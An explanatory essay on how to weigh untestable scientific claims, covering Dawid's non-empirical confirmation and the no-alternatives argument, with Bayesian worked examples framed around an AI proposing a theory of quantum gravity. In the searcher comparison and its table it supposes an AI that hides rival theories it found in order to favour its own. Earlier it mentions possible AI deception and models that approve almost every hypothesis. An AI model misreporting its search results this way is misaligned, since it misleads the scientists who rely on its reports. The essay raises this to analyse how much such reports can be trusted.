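# How humans should weigh AI scientific claims that cannot be checked empirically

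## Which scientific claims cannot be tested, and why AI makes the question urgent

Scientists normally choose between theories by testing predictions on which the theories differ. An untestable claim is a claim about the world whose distinctive predictions nobody can test before people must decide what to believe or do. Such claims turn up in physics, in the study of the distant past and in decisions about dangerous technology. Philosophers of science disagree about how far anyone may believe them.

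For most of the twentieth century, physicists could largely ignore the question of whether to trust untested theories. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, recalls that colliders then produced a steady stream of data, so physicists could usually expect a new theory to be tested within a few years. String theory, by contrast, has had confident supporters for more than three decades without any empirical confirmation. It describes particles and forces, including gravity, as the behaviour of tiny strings. AI systems have now begun to do theoretical physics too, and they work quickly.

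### Four obstacles to a test

The most familiar obstacle to testing is technology. A theory of quantum gravity would combine general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics. The predictions of rival versions differ mostly near the Planck energy, about 10^19 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, a unit of energy used in particle physics). Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in operation, reach about 1.4 × 10^4 GeV. The Planck energy is nearly a million billion times higher, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could reach it. Some physicists hope to find indirect traces at lower energies, and a theory would become testable as soon as someone found a trace that its rivals could not explain.

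Other claims concern past events that left few traces. Chemists may one day produce a living cell from simple molecules. That would show that life can begin this way, but it wouldn't establish that life on Earth did so some four billion years ago. The difficulty of testing such claims depends on how much evidence survives. The extinction of the dinosaurs left a good deal of evidence, and Dawid uses it to argue that showing a hypothesis to be highly probable is worthwhile even if conclusive confirmation may never come.

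Some claims could be tested, but the full test would be too dangerous to run or take too long to wait for. Suppose an engineer claims that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere for a century would cool the planet without disrupting the monsoons. Fully testing this would mean spraying the particles for a century on the only planet we have. Models and small trials help, but they can't replace the full test. Some claims that an AI system is safe are hard to test for the same reasons.

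The last obstacle is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions. In Bohmian mechanics, particles have definite positions at all times and a wave steers them. On the many-worlds view, there is only the wave, and every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of it. Yet in their standard forms, the two theories predict the same statistics for every measurement anyone can carry out. Philosophers call it underdetermination when several different theories fit the available data. A big enough accelerator would distinguish between rival theories of quantum gravity, but no instrument could distinguish between theories with identical predictions.

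Mathematical claims are the first of two sorts that fall outside all this. A proof settles a theorem without any experiment, and mathematicians can have a computer check each step in Lean, a programming language for the purpose. AI has already changed the field. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026) mentions AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, and of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He adds that physics has nothing like Lean. A computer can check that a theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not whether the world satisfies those assumptions.

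The other kind of claim can be tested, but only at great expense. Physicists predicted the Higgs particle in 1964 and knew what observation would count as finding it, but they had to build a very large machine before they found it in 2012. The line between the two kinds is not sharp, because it depends on when a decision has to be made. A five-year drug trial is an ordinary test for a chronic disease, but it would finish too late to guide treatment in an epidemic that will be over in five months.

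### Credence and Bayes' rule

If a claim can't be tested in time, people have to ask how strongly to believe it rather than whether it is true. Strength of belief is usually measured as a credence, a probability between 0 and 1. A person's credence before taking in a piece of evidence is called the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the credence they should hold afterwards.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a geologist in the 1970s gives a credence of 20% to the claim that an impact from space killed the dinosaurs. A colleague then finds iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites, in the clay layer that marks the extinction. The geologist estimates that the chance of such a find was 60% if an impact killed the dinosaurs and 10% if something else did. In 100 situations like this one, 20 would involve an impact, and 12 of those would show iridium. Of the other 80,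 8 would show iridium anyway. Iridium would therefore appear in 20 situations, 12 of which involved an impact, so the geologist's new credence is 60%.

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = (0.6 × 0.2) / 0.2 = 0.6

P(H|E) is the probability of H given E, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, here 0.12 + 0.08. A quicker way to calculate P(H|E) uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is right divided by its probability if the claim is wrong. Here that is 60% over 10%, or 6. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, which is 60% again.

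The 10% in this calculation is hard to estimate because it is the probability of the iridium under every alternative combined, including explanations nobody has thought of as well as volcanoes and disease. The list of alternatives is fairly short for the extinction of the dinosaurs, but it may not be for the ultimate structure of space and time.

Philosophers mostly use "confirm" to mean raising the credence a claim deserves, so evidence E confirms a claim H whenever P(H|E) > P(H). Even a rise from 20% to 21% counts. Physicists often use the word for something much stronger, proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Dawid attributes some of the misunderstanding between the two fields to this difference. From here on, "confirmation" has the weaker meaning.

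Dawid also assigns credence to a theory's viability rather than its truth. A theory is viable if it agrees with all the data that could be collected within a stated range of experiments, such as all collisions up to a certain energy. He makes this change because some of the best theories in physics are, strictly speaking, not true. The Standard Model of particle physics leaves out gravity, so physicists regard it as an approximation to something deeper, however well it predicts. A person who for that reason gives it a probability of zero can never raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Viability avoids this problem, but it is a weaker property than truth and is undefined until someone specifies the range of experiments.

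When the choice between two theories is underdetermined because they give the same probability to every possible observation, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. By Bayes' rule, a physicist who starts out thinking one is twice as probable as the other will still think so after any number of experiments. Any justification for that preference has to come from something other than the data those theories predict.

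### AI as a theorist in late 2026

AI already does a good share of the work on some theoretical physics papers. The main idea of *A local action for Kodaira–Spencer gravity* (2026), which is about a theory connected with string theory, came from the human author. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 contributed to everything else, including the literature search, calculations and writing, and OpenAI's GPT-6 then rederived some of the formulas as a check. For *Proof of the QNEC, without assumptions and under a weight* (2026), which concerns a lower limit on the energy of quantum fields, AI models found a gap in one theorem and contributed substantial ideas to an appendix. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes how AI's role might grow, from closely supervised assistants to swarms of autonomous scientists.

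In late November 2026, Chandrasekaran proposed a quantum version of general relativity for empty space, built up from the cones that light rays trace through spacetime, in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026). He developed several of the calculations and proofs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text such models process). The paper recovers the accepted formula for the entropy of black holes and, at low energies, Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objects that it offers no new prediction that anyone could test, according to *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议* (2026), a report on the dispute in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报.

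A dispute followed within days, all of it on paper. Chandrasekaran's argument puts an upper limit on a quantity he calls the gravitational clock. For the argument to work, that limit must leave a region of spacetime with some possible quantum states, but only finitely many. *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026) argues that Chandrasekaran's paper shows neither that any states remain nor that their number is finite. In a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible clock reading rises above any limit as the description gets finer, so no states remain. Whether the full theory avoids this is an open question. Oppenheim, who works on a rival approach, had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to quantising gravity in this way. They listed 21, and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and does not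 mention the other seven. Oppenheim is confident that the paper has not established its claims, though he has not checked every detail of the agents' work.

None of this amounts to a superhuman AI, meaning one more able in the relevant field than any human who could judge its work. In a July review, *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) found AI strongest at prediction, for instance of protein shapes and the weather. Their table of AI examples has only a question mark for discoveries that gave physics a new mathematical framework, as general relativity did. Chandrasekaran's paper hardly fills that gap, since it belongs to a programme that people began decades ago.

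The number of papers is already a problem. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post work before journals review it, has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three active at once. Boboris (2026), announcing the limit for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described it as a stopgap and reported 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over eight years, then did so again in two. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a fairly small group of authors for submitting many poor papers and using up the volunteer moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

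In October, the limit's first month, submissions set another record of 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). More submissions do not necessarily mean lower quality, and Boboris credits AI with making parts of research faster and easier. But moderators only screen papers, so someone still has to find out which ones are right.

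Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, calls this a verification bottleneck and wants faster checking, automated where possible. That is sensible for claims that can be checked, but it helps much less with untestable ones, because extra laboratories are no use when there is no experiment to run. Human judges may also fall behind AI in ability as well as speed. Physicists who doubt string theory can argue with its supporters as equals, but a superhuman AI would know more than they do, and they might be unable to find its mistakes or deceptions.

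### The running example

Suppose a superhuman AI proposes a theory of quantum gravity. The theory reproduces all known results and differs from its rivals only at energies no accelerator can reach. Before hearing any argument for it, a careful physicist gives it a 30% chance of being true.

That is a credence in the theory's viability up to and including the Planck energy, where the rival theories disagree. Viability at the energies accelerators reach would not distinguish between them. The 30% is a generous stipulation, since many physicists would start lower for any single theory of quantum gravity, given how many theories people have proposed and how many more there may be that nobody has thought of. A middling figure makes it easy to see how far each argument should move someone who is neither convinced of the theory nor dismissive of it. In odds, 30% is 3 to 7, so evidence with a likelihood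 ratio of a little over 2 would bring the physicist to 50%, and a ratio of 21 would bring them to 90%.

Each later section starts again from 30%, because the pieces of evidence overlap and their effects must not simply be multiplied. Suppose the AI reports that it looked for rival theories and found none, a second AI agrees, and each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports were independent, so that an error in one made an error in the other no more likely, multiplying the ratios would be correct and the physicist would end up at 79%. But if both systems learned from the same data and share the same blind spots, the second report may add almost nothing, and the physicist should stay close to the 56% justified by the first.

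## Whether anything other than a test can support a theory

The physicist in the running example has no way to test the AI's theory, so the 30% can change only if something other than a test counts as evidence. Dawid argues that some things do. He uses "non-empirical confirmation" to mean support from observations of a kind that the theory does not predict. If string theorists predicted the mass of a new particle and a collider then found the particle at that mass, that would be ordinary empirical confirmation. They might instead point out that decades of work have produced no good rival to their theory. String theory does not predict how hard it will be for physicists to invent other theories, so if the lack of rivals supports string theory at all, the support is non-empirical.

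It is easy to mistake this for the much older idea that a beautiful theory is probably right, which Dawid rejects.

### Elegance, gut feeling and mathematical fertility

Elegance sways physicists, and so does gut feeling, whether their own or a famous colleague's. Dawid has two objections to both. First, nobody can measure elegance, let alone the strength of a hunch, so two physicists who disagree can't settle the matter. Second, even a perfect measure would describe only the theory. To infer that an elegant theory is probably viable, physicists would need a reason to think that elegant theories tend to fit the world, and nothing they have observed provides one. They could count how many elegant theories later passed their tests, but that would be an argument from track record, and they would still need a way to measure elegance.

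Some physical theories lead to a great deal of new mathematics, and the philosopher Dean Rickles suggested in 2013 that this mathematical fertility is a reason to trust them. This case is harder because the argument at least starts from an observation about how research went. But Dawid sees no good reason why fertile theories should be viable more often than barren ones. He imagines a nineteenth-century mathematician studying spaces with very many dimensions, a subject that was arguably fertile because it went beyond what seemed physically realistic. A theory more complicated than the world might well produce more mathematics than the right one. Dawid leaves open that someone may yet find a connection between fertility and viability.

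A physicist can follow a hunch when choosing what to work on, but the hunch gives other people no reason to change how confident they are in a theory.

### From a failed search to a higher credence

Dawid wants arguments that resemble ordinary testing as closely as possible, and he sets three conditions:

1. The evidence is an observation about the external world, not merely about scientists and their theories.
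2. The evidence supports an intermediate hypothesis, and the theory is more likely to be viable if that hypothesis is true.
3. The theory makes predictions in principle, even if nobody can test them yet or has fully worked them out.

The requirement that a theory make predictions comes from assessing its viability rather than its truth. A theory that predicts nothing about a range of experiments trivially agrees with all their data, so there is nothing to confirm.

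In Dawid's account, the intermediate hypothesis is always that few rival theories exist, meaning few satisfactory theories that fit the existing data but predict different results for other experiments in the stated range. He thinks three kinds of observation support this hypothesis: that scientists have searched hard for a rival and found none, that the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain, and that similar theories have usually passed their tests.

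Here is the failed search with made-up numbers. Before the search, the physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI's theory has few rivals. They think the theory is 90% likely to be viable if it has few rivals and 15% likely if it has many. Its overall chance of being viable is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, which is the 30% they started with. A long search then finds no rival. The physicist thinks such a search would find nothing 90% of the time if rivals were few and, because searchers miss things, 30% of the time if they were many.

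Of 100 situations like this one, 20 would involve few rivals, and the search would fail in 18 of them. The other 80 would involve many, and the search would fail in 24. So 18 of the 42 failed searches involve few rivals, and the physicist's credence that rivals are few rises from 20% to 43%. The physicist's credence in the theory itself is then 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.15, or about 47%. The failed search triples the odds that rivals are few but only about doubles the odds of the theory, because even a theory with few rivals may be wrong.

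The condition about the external world fits this case awkwardly, because Dawid wants evidence that reaches beyond the scientists and their theories, and a failed search looks like a fact about scientists. Presumably he thinks the result also depends on how many workable theories there were to find. A failed search is evidence about both the number of workable theories and the scientists' ability to find them, and much of the argument over Dawid's view is about how to separate the two.

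### The same assumption behind tested theories

Dawid's main defence is that scientists already rely on the few-rivals hypothesis, usually without noticing, whenever they expect a tested theory to keep working. The data that fit the theory also fit every unknown rival that has agreed with it so far. If there were countless such rivals, with differing predictions for the next experiment, scientists would need extraordinary luck to have chosen one that predicts the result correctly.

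Dawid gives an example in *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), a letter to the journal Inference. In the late 1990s, two groups measured the brightness and redshift of distant exploding stars and found a pattern suggesting that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. The measurements were solid, but cosmologists took several years to agree on the conclusion because they first had to rule out other explanations or show them to be unlikely. Even then, they had to infer from seeing no other convincing explanation that there probably wasn't one. Dawid argues that if this inference is legitimate after a measurement, it can't be worthless when no measurement is available.

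That seems right, but it doesn't show how much support the step gives on its own. For the exploding stars, the data had already eliminated many explanations and more data kept coming in. In quantum gravity, all the support has to come from this step. Huggett (2014), reviewing Dawid's *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, describes Dawid's claims as being about the next level of phenomena, just out of reach of present technology, but in quantum gravity the step has to extend to the Planck energy, which is far beyond that level. The wider the gap between the energies we can test and those a theory describes, the more theories there could be that agree on everything tested so far but make different predictions within the gap.

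### Significant support and conclusive support

A rise in a theory's probability from 30% to 31% counts as confirmation, but it is too small to matter. Dawid therefore aims for what he calls significant confirmation, which can bring a theory to a substantial probability from a wide range of starting points, including fairly low ones. Conclusive confirmation would put the theory beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks non-empirical arguments can provide significant confirmation, but that they have never provided conclusive confirmation in any field of science, and he does not expect them to in physics.

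He compares such arguments to testimony. Seeing something for yourself is better than hearing about it, but enough reliable witnesses can settle a fact. In a world where non-empirical arguments had been right every time for many generations, it would be irrational to ignore them. How far to trust them in our world depends on how often theories first believed on such grounds later passed tests. The method therefore works only in fields where other theories have already passed empirical tests.

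This is also why Dawid says he has no clear view on whether to use non-empirical arguments for the multiverse, the idea that there are many universes besides ours. Nobody can ever check whether such arguments work for claims that are untestable in principle. The AI's theory of quantum gravity avoids this problem, since a big enough accelerator could test it.

Dawid concedes that no single kind of argument is significant by itself, and the example shows why. Suppose the physicist thinks quantum gravity is so difficult that searchers would miss the rivals 80% of the time, rather than 30%. The search would then fail in 18 of the 20 situations with few rivals and in 64 of the 80 with many. Credence in few rivals would rise only from 20% to 22%, and credence in the theory from 30% to 31%. The same failed search would add less support because the physicist has less confidence in the searchers.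 A good record for similar theories would help, because the searchers' incompetence would not explain that record. Dawid therefore wants at least two kinds of argument together. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) also cites this requirement in assessing the theory that the very early universe expanded enormously fast.

The philosopher Tushar Menon argues that this is still not enough, because Dawid needs to show that non-empirical confirmation can be more than negligible and has not done so. It is hard to see how anyone could show that in general, when changing one estimate can shrink a gain of 17 percentage points to one point.

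### Objections from physicists

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) accuse Dawid of changing the standard for accepting a theory. They argue that belief in a theory should rise when observations support it, not when theorists make discoveries on paper. They note that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including the steady-state theory, in which the universe has always looked much as it does now. They add that no one can know that a theory has no alternatives, and that there may be no unified theory to find if gravity is a different sort of thing from the other forces. They propose asking a theory's supporters what possible evidence would persuade them to abandon it. If none would, they say, the theory isn't scientific.

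Much of this applies to arguments from elegance, which Dawid also rejects. The AI's theory also passes their test, because its supporters could say which collisions at the Planck energy would refute it. The point about unknown alternatives is sound, but it only makes the increase in credence smaller, because a long search that finds no rivals still makes their existence somewhat less likely. In a later reply to Dawid in Inference, Ellis conceded that support for a theory can build up before anyone has made a relevant observation, though he did not change his position on the multiverse. His example was gravitational waves, which are an easier case than string theory because they follow from general relativity, which had already passed other tests.

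Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, argues that only empirical evidence can validate a theory, meaning make it reliable enough for a whole society to use. He accepts that theorists use non-empirical arguments, and that Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone had seen the sun bend starlight, but he calls this preliminary appraisal. People trust their lives to Newtonian mechanics every day, and no sensible person would do that with a prediction of string theory. Rovelli argues that putting both on one scale of credence obscures this difference. His deeper reason is that people pile up arguments for what they already believe, and an experiment can contradict those beliefs however good the arguments looked.

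Dawid agrees that only strong empirical testing can be expected to establish a theory conclusively, so he and Rovelli are closer on validation than Rovelli's tone suggests. Credences can also accommodate Rovelli's divide, since a physicist might spend a year working on a theory with a credence of 20% but refuse to board an aircraft that relied on a theory with a credence of 99%.

Rovelli's other, stronger objection is that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. String theorists call theirs the only game in town, and supporters of loop quantum gravity, the rival approach on which Rovelli works, say the same of theirs because they start from different assumptions. This casts doubt on the 90% in the running example, because having few rivals makes a theory likely to be viable only if the assumptions that excluded the other candidates are right. For instance, someone who doubts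 that a theory of gravity must also unify the forces has little reason to be impressed that only one theory does both.

Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, objects to any use of such arguments to build trust in a theory. He thinks scientists should assess theories to challenge their trust in them, by developing as many rivals as possible and comparing them all. Quantum gravity always has several candidate theories. People who say that a theory has no alternatives mean that they have judged the others too undeveloped, too speculative or too far from what they wanted. Their reasons for that judgement need examining, and citing the judgement as fresh evidence only strengthens the existing consensus.

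Oriti gives an extreme case in which scientists meet a new phenomenon and someone proposes the first explanation, usually a small extension of the accepted theory. For a short while the explanation has no rivals, so if a lack of rivals counted as support, it would gain credence merely for being early and conventional. Oriti acknowledges that Dawid's version requires a long search first, but replies that in practice long searches do find rivals, which people then rank lower.

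Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, answers that taking non-empirical support seriously is a reason to pursue alternative programmes rather than suppress them. The numbers above support this, because a failed search for rival theories is weak evidence unless it would probably have found one. A field that stops funding the search therefore weakens its own evidence. Fields may not act on this, because a trusted theory also tends to attract students and grants, and nothing in Dawid's argument prevents that.

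### Believing, accepting and pursuing a theory

Part of the disagreement arises because "trusting" a theory can mean believing it, accepting it or pursuing it. To believe a theory is to think it very probably true. To accept it as established is to treat it as true in further work and in practical decisions, as engineers do with Newtonian mechanics when they design a bridge. To pursue it is to work on it by making it more precise, drawing out its consequences and looking for tests. The philosopher Larry Laudan separated acceptance from pursuit in the 1970s. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, adopt a definition of pursuit from Peter Achinstein on which a scientist can pursue a hypothesis without thinking it probable.

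If scientists pursued only well-supported theories, new ones would never get started. Fischer (2026) discusses this as the problem of innovation in *Scientific Promise*. When Copernicus began promoting a sun-centred system, it was not yet a complete rival to the old one. He thought that further tinkering was unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better. Duerr and Fischer treat such choices as a weighing of drawbacks against benefits. On this view, a theory judged 5% likely to be true could be a better project than one judged 50% likely, if exploring it takes few resources and would open up a new field.

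It can be reasonable to pursue a theory that it would be irrational to believe. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, points out that a scientist can work on ten incompatible hypotheses at once but can't reasonably believe them all. Scientists even work with models they know to be false, such as one in which the ocean is infinitely deep. Cabrera thinks both sides of the string theory dispute have confused belief with pursuit, and that Dawid's arguments work better as reasons to pursue the theory than as reasons to believe it. One of his examples is the late string theorist Joseph Polchinski, who put the probability of string theory at 98.5%, a figure Rovelli quotes with dismay. Cabrera notes that Polchinski called such calculations "statistical games" and said the real point was that there was fascinating physics to explore.

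Much daily work in string theory fits Cabrera's reading. *Who Needs Non-Empirical Confirmation?* (2016), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, says that most string theorists use the theory as a mathematical tool for relating other theories to one another, and that their results don't depend on whether it describes the world. Dawid remarked in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* (2026) that people now often justify work on string theory by its pursuit-worthiness rather than its prospects of being correct. He attributes the change to overconfidence in the 1990s about completing the theory, and thinks the arguments for its viability look no weaker than they did 25 years ago.

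Dawid has never been content with reasons merely to pursue a theory. He argues that the strongest reason for committing to one theory over its rivals is that it is more likely to be viable, and that in a field that exists to produce knowledge, it is worth knowing that a theory is probably right. The infinitely deep ocean is a problem for the first claim, at least as a general rule. The second is harder to dismiss, and it matters more outside physics. A physicist can pursue a theory for thirty years without deciding whether to believe it, but a government that has to decide whether to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, based on an AI's theory of the climate, needs to know how likely the theory is to be right.

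### When the search happens inside a machine

The AI's theory in the running example makes predictions at the Planck energy, so it meets the condition that a theory be predictive in principle. It is less clear that anyone has the right kind of evidence about its rivals. The search for alternatives to string theory took place largely in public over several decades. Many of the searchers would have been delighted to find a rival, and anyone can read their papers. If the AI reports that it examined ten million candidate theories over a weekend and found no rival to its own, the physicist has observed only that report and has to take the word of the theory's author for how the search went.

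A full record of the search would help if people could understand it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes the prospect of theories that no human derived, built on intermediate representations that no human chose and validated by systems that no human fully oversaw. Physicists would then struggle to say which theories the search had covered, or what the AI had counted as a rival. Oriti's complaint about hidden judgements would be stronger, because physicists could not ask anyone who had made those judgements independently of the AI.

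A superhuman AI should also miss fewer rival theories than people do, so its failure to find one would be better evidence than theirs. But being good at inventing theories doesn't guarantee good judgement about them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that language models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while human experts rated weak ideas harshly. The models also consistently rated hypotheses written by language models as more novel than those of the human authors. If a model approves of nearly every hypothesis, its approval has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Such a model might be slow to reject rival theories, but it would be just as slow to find fault with the theory it started from.

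People could estimate the 30% in the calculation above, which is the chance that a search finds no rivals even though many exist. Shalyt and colleagues propose giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws, to see whether they can discover simple theories there. The same worlds could be used to test how well an AI looks for rival theories. The designers would make sure that several theories fit the data the AI receives, then count how often it reports that there is only one. If that rate were 5%, a failed search would raise the physicist's confidence from 30% to about 76%. If it were 80%, the search would raise it only to 31%. Both results assume that the AI searches as well in quantum gravity as it does in worlds that people designed.

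## The no-alternatives argument

The calculations so far have treated the chance that a search misses existing rivals as a known number. In practice people have to estimate it, and they should revise the estimate when a search finds no rivals, because the problem may be too hard for the searchers. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) includes this complication in a mathematical model and proves that a failed search still makes the theory more probable under fairly weak assumptions. The theorem does not establish how much more probable, which depends heavily on who is searching.

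### The theorem

The model has four variables. T is the claim that the theory is viable. Y is the number of rival theories that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. D is the difficulty of finding one, which depends on the problem itself and on the searchers' cleverness and computers. F is the observation that people have searched long and hard for a rival and found none. A rival must fit the existing data, predict something different, and meet the same theoretical requirements as the original.

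As in Dawid's general account, a failed search bears on T only through Y. Five assumptions make this precise:

- **A1.** For someone who already knew the number of rivals, the failed search would be no further evidence about the theory: P(T|Y, F) = P(T|Y).
- **A2.** The difficulty is independent of the number of rivals: P(D|Y) = P(D).
- **A3.** Extra rivals never make a search more likely to fail, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely to fail: P(F|Y=k, D=j) never rises with k and never falls with j.
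- **A4.** Extra rivals never make the theory more likely to be viable: P(T|Y=k) never rises with k.
- **A5.** The number of rivals makes a real difference at least once. There are two numbers i < k, both with some probability of being the true one, for which P(T|Y=i) > P(T|Y=k) and, at some possible level of difficulty, P(F|Y=i, D=j) > P(F|Y=k, D=j).

It follows that P(T|F) > P(T).

The proof compares each possible number of rivals, i, with every larger number, k. Using A1 and A2, Dawid and his co-authors can write the change in the theory's probability as a sum over all such pairs and all levels of difficulty:

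P(T|F) − P(T) = (1 / P(F)) × Σ P(D=j) P(Y=i) P(Y=k) × [P(T|Y=i) − P(T|Y=k)] × [P(F|Y=i, D=j) − P(F|Y=k, D=j)]

A4 ensures that the difference involving T is never negative, and A3 does the same for the difference involving F. By A5, at least one term is positive, so the sum is positive.

A second theorem covers the objection that every theory has infinitely many rivals. It extends A3 and A4 so that a failed search and a viable theory are each no more likely with infinitely many rivals than with a finite number. A failed search then still raises the theory's probability for anyone who isn't certain that the number is infinite, but the rise can be tiny. For example, a physicist might be 99% sure that there are infinitely many rivals, in which case they think the theory has no chance of being viable. They see a 1% chance that there are no rivals, in which case they think the theory is 90% likely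 to be viable, so its overall probability is 0.9%. If a search would fail half the time with infinitely many rivals and always with none, a failed search raises this to 1.8%.

### People and an AI as searchers

Suppose the theory in the running example has either no rivals (probability 0.2) or exactly five (0.8). It is 90% likely to be viable if it has no rivals and 15% likely if it has five, which gives the usual overall probability of 30%. A search for rivals always fails if there are none. If there are five, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is within the searchers' abilities and 90% of the time when it is too hard for them. The problem has a 50% chance of being too hard for human physicists.

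In 100 situations like this one, 20 have no rivals, and all 20 searches fail. The other 80 have five rivals. In 40 of these, the problem is within the physicists' abilities, and 4 searches fail. In the other 40 it is too hard, and 36 searches fail, which brings the total to 60. The theory is viable in 18 of the 20 failed searches without rivals and in 6 of the 40 with rivals, so the physicist's credence rises from 30% to 24 out of 60, or 40%. The formula gives the same 10-point rise: 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.1.

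The problem was too hard in 46 of the same 60 failures, so the physicist's credence that this problem is too hard rises from 50% to 77%. The physicist has learned more from the search about the limits of physicists than about quantum gravity.

Suppose a stronger AI does the search, with only a 10% chance that the problem is too hard for it. If there are five rivals, it misses them all 18% of the time rather than 50%, so its failure to find one raises the physicist's confidence in the theory to about 59%. But suppose the AI also reports "none found" in 30% of the cases where it did find a rival, perhaps because it favours its own theory. Because the physicist sees only the report, confidence in the theory falls back to about 43%.

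| Searcher | Chance of "none found" if there are five rivals | Theory viable (was 30%) | Problem too hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human physicists | 50% | 40% | 77% (was 50%) |
| Stronger AI | 18% | 59% | 27% (was 10%) |
| Stronger AI that hides 30% of its finds | 43% | 43% | 17% (was 10%) |

The AI's greater ability adds 19 percentage points over the human search, but a modest tendency to hide rival theories removes 16 of them. Judging whether an AI reports honestly is a separate problem.

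Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support "too hard" more than it supports the theory, and that the comparison can depend on how one measures support. Here, with human searchers, the probability of "too hard" rises more than the theory's, both in percentage points and in proportion. With the AI, the theory's probability rises by more points (29 against 17), but the probability of "too hard" rises more in proportion, by a factor of 2.7 compared with roughly 2 for the theory.

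### How small the rise can be

These figures depend heavily on the 20% chance of no rivals, which the theorem does not supply. In *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, Menon (2018) directs his complaint about negligible support at this theorem in particular. He thinks it gives substantial support only if one chooses the prior probabilities for the number of rivals in an implausible way, which he calls gerrymandering.

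The example supports his mathematical point. If the chance of no rivals is 2% instead of 20% and everything else stays the same, the theory's probability starts at 16.5%. The human search raises it to 18%, and even the stronger AI's honest search raises it only to 23%. A better searcher can't make up for a strong prior belief that rivals exist, because most failed searches are then cases where rivals exist but the search missed them.

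Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that people can plausibly hold the priors he needs in a successful research field. A run of correct predictions in the field suggests that its theories had few rivals. The 2014 paper suggests using what people have learned about the number of rivals to earlier, similar theories as the prior for the new one. This answers the charge of gerrymandering in principle, but it requires showing that the earlier theories are similar enough to the new one. The successes Dawid has in mind come from energies that accelerators can reach, whereas the AI's theory differs from its rivals at the Planck energy. A physicist who thinks the record is still relevant at that energy may well start with a prior of 20%, while one who doesn't has little reason to go above 2%.

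A theory's credence depends mainly on how probable it is that the theory has very few rivals, and the expected number of rivals matters little. Dawid and colleagues show that a physicist can be 99% sure that a theory has at most ten rivals and still have an infinite expected number of them, if the physicist spreads the remaining 1% over ever larger numbers in the right way. A failed search can make the expected number finite, for instance if the chance that the search fails when there are k rivals is 1/k. After that, no evidence can make it infinite again.

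### Difficulty that also affects the theory

A2 is questionable because a problem's difficulty may be related to how many rival theories it has. Perhaps quantum gravity has many rival theories precisely because it allows strange mathematics that nobody knows how to search. If so, the cases with five rivals are also the hard ones. Suppose that the problem is too hard for human searchers 90% of the time when there are five rivals. The search then misses them 82% of the time, and the theory's probability rises only from 30% to 33%. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without A2, so the argument can still show that the probability rises, but the size of the increase remains in doubt.

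A more awkward problem with A1 is that the model has no direct link between the difficulty, D, and the theory's chances. D includes the cleverness of the scientists, and scientists from the same field, often the same people, proposed the theory. If the problem is too hard for them to find the theory's rivals, it may also have been too hard for them to find the right theory. Suppose a theory with five rivals has a 25% chance of being viable if its inventors were capable of solving the problem and a 5% chance if it was too hard for them. The average is still 15%, so the physicist still starts at 30%. But when five rivals exist and a search finds none, the problem is usually too hard, so the human search now raises the theory's probability to 35% rather than 40%.

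With other numbers, the failed search could even lower the physicist's credence. This matters more when the same AI proposes the theory and looks for its rivals, because a blind spot in one task is likely to affect the other.

### Whether fewer rivals make a theory more likely to be right

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, challenges A4, even though it seems close to common sense. He asks why the probability of a particular theory should depend on how many others exist, since scientists work out a theory and then judge it on the evidence rather than drawing one at random. Dawid and his co-authors justify A4 by noting that scientists have no perfectly reliable way of choosing the true theory when false ones also fit the data. Van Basshuysen replies that this is a fact about scientists, so anyone who uses it to assess the theory is already relying on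 non-empirical evidence, the practice the argument was supposed to justify.

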